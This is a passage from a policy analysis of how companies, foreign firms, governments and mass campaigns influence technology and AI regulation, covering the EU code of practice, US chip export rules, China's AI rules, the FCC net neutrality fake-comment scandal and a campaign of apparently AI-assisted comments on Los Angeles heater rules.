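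Meta refused to sign the code. Nemitz and Oueslati date its announcement to February 2025, before the third draft existed. Corporate Europe Observatory describes Meta's early position as conditional and reports that its chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. The drafters made significant changes and Meta still didn't sign, so concessions evidently don't guarantee a signature.

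xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes the Commission's notice about this. xAI's choice fits what a source at an AI governance group told Corporate Europe Observatory, that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The safety measures may have survived partly because companies were more worried about another chapter.

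### Did the code settle at existing practice?

A code that committed companies only to what they already did would have changed little, and on some measures the final text was close to existing practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the first draft appeared. OpenAI's 2023 framework covered cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, which are close to the four risks in the final text.

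This was partly deliberate. The chairs began by reviewing companies' existing practices, and the second draft listed "established practice" among the criteria for choosing risks. That helps explain why discrimination was easier to remove from the code than biological weapons. Companies' frameworks already included tests for weapons risks, so they had less reason to object to a duty they were largely meeting.

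The code's publication requirement arguably fell below existing practice. Leading developers usually released system cards with new models, and the chairs cited this practice when they allowed system cards as a substitute for full reports. Under the final text, a company can publish just a summary, or nothing if it considers publication unnecessary for managing the risks. Most companies will probably continue to publish, but one that stopped might not break the code.

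The code went further than existing practice on outside evaluation and incidents. Government institutes and private evaluators had tested some frontier models before release, but the companies had chosen when to invite them and on what terms. Signatories now need a specific reason to go without outside evaluators. They also have to report serious incidents to a regulator by fixed deadlines and give it their frameworks without redactions. They are also expected to assign clear responsibility for systemic risk. A large company can meet this expectation partly by putting a senior executive who doesn't run research or products in charge of monitoring risk, but it may choose another arrangement that suits its structure.

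Even where the code matches what companies already did, it makes those practices harder to abandon. Signatories can still rewrite their frameworks whenever a competitor releases a better model, but they have to record the reasons and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a "minimum standard of practice" that may influence expectations elsewhere.

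### Enforcement

Companies had a year to adjust before the Commission could act against them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for four months, which is too little time to judge how much the code has changed what companies do.

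How strict the code is in practice will depend largely on how the AI Office interprets its more flexible terms. Companies must take "appropriate" safety measures, and the glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose". The AI Office could use that definition to demand the best available protection or to accept a company's own judgement. It also chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the code consistently, so signatories that commented on the drafts can now regularly discuss what the final text means.

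## Foreign firms and governments as commenters

The American developers that commented on the EU code were trying to change a foreign jurisdiction's requirements. Foreign companies do the same in Washington and Beijing. A company's nationality can affect how it takes part, what it has to disclose and perhaps how much officials trust it, but researchers have barely studied these effects in comment periods.

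### Four channels

A South Korean AI developer that sells its model in the United States can try to get a federal agency to narrow an incident-reporting rule in several ways. It can submit a comment from Seoul under its own name, or its Californian subsidiary can comment as an American employer. It can also work through a trade association, which needn't disclose which member wanted a particular clause, or ask the South Korean government to object.

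A foreign government can comment in the docket like anyone else, but unlike a company, it can also comment through the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country that plans a technical regulation likely to affect trade notifies the other members, and they can reply in writing. The country must consider their comments but doesn't have to follow them. A WTO guide recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments and describes ePing, an online platform where governments and companies can follow the notifications. Members submitted a record 5,206 notifications in 2025, according to Business and Maritime West Africa.

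If a written reply does not resolve a government's concern, that government can raise it with the other members in the committee that oversees the agreement. China did so in June 2023 over the EU's proposed cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, and the WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) lists no other country as supporting China.

*Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo 2024) points out that the committee already discusses rules on digital products, including AI. A later article, *From Transparency to Standards* (Azevedo 2025), considers how the agreement could make AI regulation more transparent and keep national rules from diverging. However, the agreement covers goods, and people mostly use frontier models as online services, so a government could reasonably decide that it doesn't have to notify an AI safety rule.

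### What US law asks of foreign commenters

The Administrative Procedure Act lets anyone, including foreign firms and governments, comment on a proposed federal rule. An agency has the same duty to answer a significant comment from abroad as a domestic one.

Disclosure rules apply mainly to people paid to represent others. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires people who try to influence US policy on behalf of a foreign government or company to register and report their work, unless an exemption applies. It covers agents working inside the United States, so a foreign company that files its own comment from abroad generally doesn't have to register.

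Lobbyists for foreign companies can usually avoid registering under the Foreign Agents Registration Act by registering under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which requires less. That Act doesn't count a written comment in a public docket as a lobbying contact, so lobbying records may not mention the comment. The docket shows the company's name but may not mention its foreign owner.

In December 2024 the Justice Department proposed to narrow the commercial exemptions in the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which many representatives of foreign companies use. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2025) warned in *Department of Justice Proposes Amendments to Regulations Implementing Foreign Agents Registration Act* that this would create more uncertainty and risk for them. The proposal drew only 16 substantive comments, according to FARA.us' *Comment Period for FARA Rulemaking Closes*. One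 law firm objected to a test based on the "totality of the circumstances" and asked for a clearer safe harbour, meaning conditions under which a representative would definitely not have to register.

### How often foreign firms comment, and whether they succeed

The large studies of comments don't answer either question, because neither Spangher and colleagues nor *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* separates foreign commenters from domestic ones. In both datasets, the South Korean developer's comment would count as a business comment, whichever office sent it.

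When the Commerce Department proposed changes in 2023 to its rules on unfairly priced and subsidised imports, 49 parties commented within a month, including seven governments and 20 trade associations and coalitions. Crowell & Moring's *Comment Window Closes for Proposed Commerce Antidumping and Countervailing Duty Rules* (2023) reports that 31 of the 49 raised concerns, 12 supported the proposal but suggested changes, and six supported it as written. US steel and aluminium producers broadly favoured the proposal, while foreign governments and producers opposed its most contentious parts. Foreign participation was probably unusually high because the rules apply to foreign goods, and a rule on hospital software would presumably attract much less.

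The evidence on lobbying is better. Jieun Lee's *Foreign lobbying through domestic subsidiaries* (2024) traced the ultimate owners of companies that filed reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Subsidiaries with majority foreign owners accounted for nearly 20% of corporate lobbying spending in 2015–2016, about as much as all the foreign lobbying reported under FARA. They also lobbied more often and spent more than American multinationals of similar size in the same industries.

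In another study, Lee found that American companies generally maintained or increased their political activity after foreign takeovers, and shifted it towards subjects that matter to multinationals, such as trade and intellectual property. A foreign company that buys a politically active American firm may therefore also acquire its contacts in Washington.

Shim and Stone's *Foreign Agents*, a study of lobbying by 969 large non-US companies from 1999 to 2017, gives a reason to expect foreign companies to do worse. It argues that officials believe a company less when its interests seem to differ from those of the United States, so the company has less reason to lobby. Companies from close allies should suffer least, and foreign companies with US subsidiaries did increase their lobbying more in response to trade disputes when their home countries were closely aligned with Washington. American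 companies on the Fortune Global 500 list also lobbied more than the foreign companies on it, even though there were fewer American ones.

The two studies compare different companies, so this result may not contradict Lee's. Lee looked at subsidiaries already operating in the United States, while Shim and Stone included large foreign companies with little or no American business, which have less reason to lobby in Washington. Neither study measured whether foreign companies got what they asked for. Shim and Stone therefore tested the "liability of foreignness", a theory about lobbying success, using only data on lobbying effort.

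Foreign companies may be at less of a disadvantage when they comment than when they lobby privately. An official who distrusts a foreign company can still check the engineering data in its comment. A foreign company also has less need to comment when an American supplier or customer wants the same change.

### The chip and model-weight rule of January 2025

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an export rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced AI chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and set quotas for some. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time.

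The bureau issued the rule in interim final form, so it took effect before anyone outside government could comment. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. Commenters therefore lacked the leverage that the threat of a lawsuit usually gives them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The rule takes effect |
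| 7 May 2025 | The press reports that the Trump administration plans to withdraw it |
| 13 May 2025 | The department announces that it won't enforce the rule |
| 15 May 2025 | Deadline for comments, and the date when most requirements would have begun to apply |
| 26 February 2026 | A replacement goes to the White House for review |
| March 2026 | The department withdraws the replacement |
| 19 November 2026 | A new interim final rule formally rescinds the old one |

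The department dropped the rule two days before the comment deadline, which Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* both give as 15 May. Some comments had probably arrived by then. The department announced this in a press release that called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office. The department's stated aim was to keep the United States ahead in AI.

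Nvidia, which makes most of the chips concerned, opposed the rule as soon as it was announced, without waiting for the comment period, and called it "unprecedented and misguided". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) describes Nvidia's objections. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, US scraps Biden administration’s curb on AI chip exports* (2025) reports that Microsoft and Oracle also complained that the rule would hurt their business abroad without achieving its purpose.

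All three companies are American, but on this rule their interests matched those of their foreign customers. A data-centre company in a country with a quota could leave much of the argument to Nvidia, which wanted to sell it more chips. Foreign governments objected too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the reversal came "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies".

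Commercial diplomacy is another possible explanation. The announcement came on the same day that Nvidia completed a deal with Humain, a Saudi AI company (Stratfor, *Washington Announces Rescission of AI Diffusion Rule as Nvidia Seals Humain Deal*, 2025). A foreign buyer with billions to spend might well have more influence on officials than a foreign commenter. But the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the department had to act by 15 May to spare companies the new requirements.

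Comments therefore explain little or none of the withdrawal. The change of president probably mattered most, since the new administration rejected the previous one's approach to AI exports altogether. Public and private pressure from companies and allied governments may have hastened the decision or made it easier.

The bureau gave comments more credit for its plans to revise another chip rule from the same month, which required chip manufacturers to check their customers. It said the revisions would respond to "requests from the public" for additional due diligence procedures, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The November 2026 rule then made some of the checks harder to satisfy. Companies can apparently win a promise of changes through comments and still face stricter requirements when the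 politics of chip exports change.

### A replacement without prior comment

The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after the department stopped enforcing it. In May 2026, the GAO decided that the department's non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule and should have been submitted to Congress. The GAO noted that the department hadn't used notice and comment or any similar process when it decided to stop enforcement.

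The department had sent a replacement to the White House in February but withdrew it in March. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking, couldn't explain the withdrawal but expected a revised version soon. The next rule came in November.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. It adds licence requirements for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. Companies also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

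American companies in those five countries are exempt from the second requirement if certain reports are filed. A Malaysian data-centre company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can receive without one. The Malaysian company can comment until 19 January 2027, but it has had to follow the rule since 19 November. Its government can comment too, although the bureau has warned that it may consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. A government that depends on exports to the United States might prefer to object privately.

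It is unclear who will decide what to do with the comments. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Neither suggests that comments prompted the new restrictions.

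Comments could still change the details. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the amount of computing power that triggers the data-centre requirement, and on how the bureau adds it up across linked sites. A higher threshold in a later version would be a measurable change, but outsiders might not see all the evidence behind it. The bureau lets commenters file confidential business information alongside a public version of their comments, and the figures that persuade officials could well be confidential.

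### China's generative AI measures of 2023

China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. According to *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions* (Cai and Zhu, 2023), it issued the final text with six other government bodies on 13 July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. They were China's first binding regulation on generative AI. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (Sun and Zeng) compares the draft and final versions in detail.

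| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data | Be able to guarantee that data are authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Take "effective measures" to improve these qualities |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | No fixed deadline for retraining |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan ($1,400 to $14,000) | No amount stated |
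| Profiling users | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Research and internal use | Not clearly excluded | Outside the rules unless the service is offered to the public |
| Services from abroad | No specific enforcement power | Officials can arrange "technical measures" against them |

The change on training data probably helped developers most. Nobody can guarantee the accuracy of billions of web pages, so even a careful company could have broken the draft rule. Quartz's *China is already softening its strict stance on AI* compares the draft with the final wording, which requires companies to make an effort rather than achieve a perfect result. The regulator also removed a sentence that made providers responsible for the legitimacy of their data sources (Library of Congress, 2023), though the final text still requires them to use lawful sources.

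Removing the fines helped companies less than it appears to. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* describes the change as the deletion of "capped fines", which the draft had limited to 100,000 yuan. The final rules refer instead to penalties in other laws. Under China's personal data law, for example, a company that mishandled personal data might be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover.

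Other deletions could have similarly modest effects. The regulator dropped the duty to verify users' real names, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) cautions that other rules may still require providers to do so. The removal of the ban on profiling, which Zhong Lun's *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations* also records, is a clearer gain for companies. They can infer users' characteristics from what users type into a chatbot, within the limits of other laws.

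Researchers gained from the narrower scope. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) describes the words "to the public" as an important addition. The rules don't apply to a university that trains and tests a model, or to a German carmaker that uses one only inside its Shanghai office, unless they open the model to the public in mainland China. This boundary is practical for ordinary research, but it means these rules don't cover a dangerous model before release.

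Foreign providers did worse than domestic ones in one respect. If a service offered from abroad breaks the rules, the regulator can have other bodies take technical measures against it, possibly including blocking. The final text, in Pekingnology's translation, also restates that foreign investors in generative AI must follow China's investment laws.

### Why nobody can assign the credit

The Cyberspace Administration invited comments on the 2023 draft but didn't publish them or explain how it had dealt with them. Foreign chambers of commerce also comment on Chinese drafts, and some publish their own letters. A chamber's letter can show what its members wanted, but not whether Baidu, a Chinese university or another ministry had asked for the same thing, perhaps earlier and more forcefully.

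Changes to the Chinese rules are harder to attribute to commenters than changes in California or to the US health-software rule, where readers could check them against published comments. An outside researcher can compare the two Chinese texts but has no list of requests to check the changes against. A change that matches one chamber's published letter would look like a success for that chamber simply because the other letters remain secret.

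At least two other explanations for the softer text are plausible. The regulator published the draft alone but issued the final version with six other bodies, some of which are responsible for economic growth and technology. Those bodies may have insisted on changes that companies also wanted. China's leadership was also trying to encourage the technology industry. The day before the final rules appeared, Pekingnology reported on a "boost shot to Big Tech" from the country's second-ranking leader. The final text gives "equal importance to development and security", which fits that policy.

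The changes slightly favour a domestic explanation. Looser duties on training data mainly helped companies that offered chatbots to the Chinese public. In 2023 most of these were Chinese, and OpenAI didn't officially offer ChatGPT in China. The new power over services from abroad is hard to see as a concession to foreign companies. Foreign companies may have helped to win the exclusion for internal use, but Chinese manufacturers and banks wanted it too.

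### The companion-chatbot rules of 2026

China has since used the same kind of process for another set of AI rules. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional connections with users. It and four other government bodies issued the final rules in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July.

The draft covered emotional interaction between people and AI in general terms. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), the final rules apply to services offering "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research. But these services are exempt only if they don't involve sustained emotional interaction, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), so a homework tutor that encourages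 a lonely child to treat it as a friend could still be covered.

Companies selling ordinary business software gained the most from this change, and they may have asked for it. The regulator could equally have decided on its own that a parcel-tracking bot didn't need a protocol for emotional crises.

The final rules kept the draft's main safeguards. Providers must still send reminders to people who have used a service continuously for more than two hours. They must also intervene when users show signs of dependency or extreme distress, and may not design a service to replace users' social relationships.

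Some of China's largest AI companies responded by withdrawing features. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen planned to disable customised agents by the day the rules took effect. Doubao attributed this to product adjustments. Tencent had already removed a similar feature in June, and users protested that they had lost their chat histories. These companies presumably had better access to Chinese regulators than any foreign chamber did, but whatever they asked for, the final rules imposed duties they apparently preferred to avoid.

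## Mass comment campaigns and the 2017 net neutrality docket

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC published more than 22 million comments on the proposal, and investigators later found that most of them were fake. Supporters and opponents of the repeal each filed millions of fake comments.

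### Copied, falsely attributed and computer-generated comments

*Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, distinguishes three kinds of comments that people often call "fake" or "spam". In a mass comment campaign, a sponsor organises many identical or nearly identical comments. A falsely attributed comment carries the name of someone who didn't submit it. A computer-generated comment is written by software.

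These can overlap but don't always. If 50,000 members of an environmental group each click a button to send the same letter, that is a mass campaign with 50,000 real supporters. If a lobbyist signs a neighbour's name to one carefully argued letter, the comment is falsely attributed, even though it involved no campaign or software.

The text of a comment shows whether it is a copy, but not whether the person named on it agreed to send it. Pew Research Center (2017) found that 94% of the net neutrality comments used text that appeared more than once, and that seven texts made up 38% of the total. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second. These bursts look suspicious, but they could also come from a group uploading genuine signatures it had collected over weeks.

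Varied wording doesn't prove that comments came from different people either. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* reproduces a template sentence in favour of the repeal, with six blanks. The first can be filled with "urge", "advocate" or "encourage", and the others have 2, 4, 5, 3 and 4 options, which makes 1,440 possible versions of the sentence. Language models can now vary the wording of whole letters.

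### Who sent 18 million fake comments

In May 2021, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published the results of a three-year investigation. According to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, her office found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Almost all of the fake comments came from three sources.

| Source | Fake comments | Position | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies working for the broadband industry | Over 8.5 million | For repeal | Real people, without their consent |
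| A 19-year-old student in California | Over 7.7 million | Against repeal | Made up |
| Unknown | Over 1.6 million | Against repeal | Made up, many with foreign addresses |

That leaves roughly 4 million comments that the investigators did not classify as fake.

Broadband for America, a coalition whose members include AT&T and Comcast, ran the industry's campaign. It spent $4.2 million generating the comments, or about 50 cents each. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposed the repeal, puts the industry's spending at more than $8 million (ProMarket, 2021), perhaps because that figure includes other campaign costs. According to internal documents, the campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

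Broadband for America hired six lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. They were supposed to offer prizes such as gift cards to people who agreed to comment, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Instead, they took names and addresses they already had and claimed those people had agreed. One company copied hacked personal details that someone had posted online. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

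Three of the companies, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed in 2021 to pay more than $4.4 million. Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC's Net Neutrality* (2021) reported that they were responsible for more than 5.3 million fake comments. In 2023, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay another $615,000, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law, although the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. The penalties therefore fell on the contractors, not the companies that paid for the campaign. A sponsor that asks few questions about how its contractors get signatures seems to run little legal risk, at least in New York. The attorney general recommended stronger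 laws and technical barriers to automated bulk submissions.

Even specialists have confused the figures. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article based on the Administrative Conference's report, gives the number of falsely attributed comments as 9.3 million. That matches the total of the student's comments and those of unknown origin, all of which used invented names. It omits the 8.5 million comments filed in the names of real people, which did the most obvious harm to individuals. Feld quotes one person who found a comment in their dead father's name.

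### Did the numbers change the rule?

On 14 December 2017, the FCC voted to repeal its net neutrality rules. The commissioners split along party lines (Walker, 2021, *Millions of fake commenters asked the FCC to end net neutrality*).

The balance of opinion in the docket depended heavily on which comments were counted. Six of the seven most repeated texts opposed the net neutrality rules, but more of the fake comments supported the rules than opposed them. According to Fortune (2017), the data scientist Jeff Kao set aside the duplicates and suspected fakes and found that over 99% of the remaining, individually written comments supported keeping the rules, which would have required the FCC to drop its proposal.

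Pai denied that the numbers had mattered. In letters to senators, the FCC (2018) said it didn't tally comments and hadn't relied on or cited any that only stated support or opposition. Vice reported that the final order cited no consumer comments. The FCC had never required commenters to prove their identity. When people complained that someone had used their name, it invited them to file a statement saying so in the same docket.

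Stanford RegLab hosts Cassandra Handan-Nader's dataset of nearly 24 million comments, each marked to show whether the FCC's final order cited it. The total is higher than the attorney general's, probably because several million comments arrived after the official deadline. In *Do fake online comments pose a threat to regulatory policymaking?* (2022), Handan-Nader used a search algorithm and a neural network to look for relevant information across the whole docket, and found that the FCC had cited much of it by relying on interest groups, as it had for years, even though fake comments outnumbered the others three to one.

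This supports Pai's claim that the fakes didn't stop the FCC from finding the substantive arguments. It doesn't show that the arguments affected the decision, since agencies often cite comments they go on to reject. Handan-Nader also concludes that the fakes may have made the docket a less accurate measure of how many people cared. That would be a problem for a senator trying to learn how voters felt, though an FCC lawyer drafting the order could ignore it.

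The 2022 law review article concludes that mass, falsely attributed and computer-generated comments "do not represent a crisis". The researchers interviewed staff at several agencies, including the FCC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and didn't claim that their sample was representative. Feld objects that career staff are the wrong people to ask, because political appointees, Congress and the press pay more attention to popularity. The objection is a good one, and the phrase "intellectual cover" suggests that the campaign's organisers agreed. But Feld has no direct evidence that the comments influenced any of these people, and Pai's party already had the votes.

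According to Feld, the Administrative Conference's report also said that federal laws against false statements probably do not cover these comments, because a false statement must be "material" to break those laws and the comments are too unimportant to qualify. By that reasoning, forging comments does not break those laws as long as agencies ignore the forgeries.

### Who organises campaigns

Most rules never attract a campaign. Judge-Lord's dissertation chapter *Public Pressure* covers 42,426 dockets open for comment on Regulations.gov from 2005 to 2020. Campaigns targeted only 816, or about 2%, but those dockets received 99% of the 58 million comments. More than a third of proposed rules drew no comments.

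Judge-Lord looked for ten-word phrases that appeared in at least 100 comments, then worked with research assistants to identify the organisation behind each set. Ten organisations, nine of them environmental groups, mobilised 44% of all comments, and the top 100 mobilised at least three quarters. The table compares two advocacy groups with two business sponsors.

| Organisation | Rules it commented on | Campaigns | Comments mobilised |
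|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Resources Defense Council | 530 | 62 | 5.9 million |
| Sierra Club | 591 | 110 | 5.1 million |
| Axcess Financial, a payday lender | 4 | 1 | 696,000 |
| American Petroleum Institute | 399 | 3 | 615,000 |

The Petroleum Institute also worked through front groups, so its three campaigns are an undercount. Even so, it usually commented without one.

Judge-Lord explains this pattern by who gains from a wider argument. A trade association that does well in technical discussions with officials has little reason to involve the public. An advocacy group that is losing those discussions may do better if thousands of people and a few members of Congress join in. This explanation predicts that businesses will run campaigns mainly to counter opposing ones, and Judge-Lord finds that almost all of their campaigns do this.

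The broadband campaign fits that account, since net neutrality had many vocal supporters. Judge-Lord finds that "astroturf" campaigns, which manufacture an appearance of public support, are rare, but the data exclude this one, the largest known example, because the FCC runs its own comment system outside Regulations.gov. The data may also undercount such campaigns at the agencies they do cover, because a researcher reading a docket can only sometimes spot deception, whereas the New York investigators had internal company documents.

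### When a campaign coincides with a change

According to Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, Steven Balla and colleagues examined 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules to test whether campaigns influence the agency. The EPA referred to form letters less often than to organisations' detailed comments. Changes to the rules, such as the start date or the number of businesses covered, also matched the requests in detailed comments better than those in form letters.

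Judge-Lord thinks it is wrong to compare the influence of mass letters with that of lawyers' comments. The Sierra Club's lawyers may write a long comment while its digital team collects signatures on a short letter seeking the same result. If the EPA cites the lawyers and ignores the letter, the letter may still have helped by showing that the lawyers had public support. Balla and colleagues' method also counts each organisation's letters as a separate campaign, which gives almost 50 campaigns per rule, but Judge-Lord usually finds no more than two or three coalitions behind them.

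Judge-Lord took a random sample of rules, grouped the commenters into coalitions and coded whether each coalition got the outcome it wanted. He found little evidence that campaigns directly made coalitions more successful. The comparison is difficult because groups choose when to campaign. A group that campaigns mainly when it expects to lose will have a poor record even if its campaigns help. Other groups campaign to celebrate a rule they already like, which can make campaigns look more effective than they are.

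The president's party may matter more than either. Most commenters supported the Obama administration's draft rules and opposed the Trump administration's, because the big groups that mobilise commenters lean Democratic. President Obama's plan to limit carbon emissions from power plants drew 4.4 million comments, more than any other rule in the data, and the EPA adopted it. The Trump administration's proposal to repeal the plan drew another 1.9 million, most of them presumably opposed, and the EPA repealed it anyway. Someone who studied only the first docket could easily have concluded that the comment campaign got the plan adopted.

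### The route through Congress

Mass comment campaigns seem more likely to work indirectly, through Congress. Judge-Lord found that members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rulemaking when advocacy groups mobilised the public, and that coalitions with more legislators on their side were more successful. Unlike people who send form letters, a senator can question an agency head at a hearing or threaten the agency's budget.

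Legislators side disproportionately with business coalitions, which puts the groups that run most campaigns at a disadvantage. An advocacy group may spend months persuading 200,000 people to write and gain three allies in Congress, while the opposing industry already has ten. This suggests that the half-million fake letters to Congress may have been a better investment for the broadband industry than the comments to the FCC, although nobody has measured their effect.

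Public pressure can also influence other governments. Feld credits public feeling about net neutrality for the laws that California and other states passed after the repeal. If that is right, the genuine comments did not stop the FCC's repeal but were part of a movement that led to state laws.

Campaigns might also slow a rule down. *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Corcoran 2023) describes how federal agencies have no common policy for screening comments and how some hire contractors to sort them by theme. There is very little evidence on delay, however. Judge-Lord cites one study by Stuart Shapiro that compared the number of comments with the time a rule took, but it covered only nine rules and found no general pattern.

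Officials can group identical letters quickly, so an ordinary form-letter campaign probably takes them days rather than months to process. Thousands of letters with different wording and real arguments would take longer. Even a short delay could matter late in a president's term, as the fate of the Commerce Department's frontier reporting proposal suggests.

### Campaigns over AI rules

When California wrote its rules on automated decisions, a consumer campaign sent most of the first-round comments, but the board still cut the draft that the campaign supported. The state chamber of commerce backed the suggestions of the legislators who got involved, which fits Judge-Lord's finding about which side legislators tend to take. The campaign was tiny by federal standards, though, and a larger one might have reached more legislators.

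AI safety groups should probably not expect form letters to save a testing requirement. They could use a campaign to get legislators involved, ideally before the agency writes its proposal, and also submit a technical comment that the agency has to answer. With the Volcker Rule, for example, Occupy the SEC's technical comment seems to have influenced the rule's definitions more than the form letters did.

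Creators' unions are in a better position than most groups because their members have facts that officials lack. Officials are likely to treat near-identical letters, like the two objecting to copyright exceptions in the federal AI consultations, as a single comment. If a union instead surveyed 2,000 illustrators about lost commissions and their licensing fees, it could give the agency figures to use or rebut. Members could still send letters to Congress, where the number of letters matters more.

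AI companies could run much larger campaigns than either, because they can reach their users inside the product. Judge-Lord's account suggests that they would do this mainly after safety groups or unions had mobilised. They would also need better proof of consent than the broadband industry had, because clicking past a pop-up is poor evidence that a user supports a position on incident reporting.

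Asking customers to write in their own words carries a different risk, that their comments may support the case for the rule. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed limits on payday loans in 2016, Axcess Financial had its shop staff collect comments from borrowers. Many wrote that they didn't want their local shop to close. One asked to keep getting loans so they would have time to start paying them back. That was close to the problem the bureau wanted to fix, and to the practice Axcess said it didn't engage in. If a company asked users of its companion chatbot to oppose a safety rule, many of their comments might similarly describe how dependent they had become on the chatbot.

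## AI-written comments and the Southern California heater rules

In June 2025, air regulators in the Los Angeles area rejected rules meant to move households from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. A single campaign had sent them more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Legislators and journalists now cite the case as an example of AI-written comments defeating a regulation. There is good evidence that a company selling AI tools ran the campaign, and that some of the people named on the emails say they never sent them. There is much weaker evidence that AI wrote the emails or that the emails decided the vote.

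### The campaign and the agency's check

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for about 17 million people. Its proposed rules would have required manufacturers to raise heat pumps to 30% of their heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and to pay $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The rules wouldn't have banned gas heaters. The agency expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

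Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick to organise opposition. The company has advertised itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said it had contacted more than half a million people from its database and generated over 20,000 messages. In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times used public records to reveal the campaign's methods in a report that Government Technology also published as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Klink didn't tell the newspaper who had paid. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, but that doesn't show the utility paid for the emails.

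The agency's staff had been suspicious from the start. One email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. Staff asked 172 of the people named on the emails whether they had sent them. Only five answered, of whom two said they had and three said they knew nothing about the emails.

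Even if the five people who answered were a random sample, the share of the 20,000 emails sent without the named person's knowledge could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't a random sample, since someone who has just learned of a forged email has more reason to reply than someone who clicked a button months ago and forgot. *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a Fast Company article reposted by QOSHE, reports that a Sierra Club campaigner later reached four more people on the list, and all four denied sending anything. The Sierra Club had supported the rules, so a neutral investigator should repeat that check. Takemura reported in March 2026 that nobody had yet opened a formal investigation.

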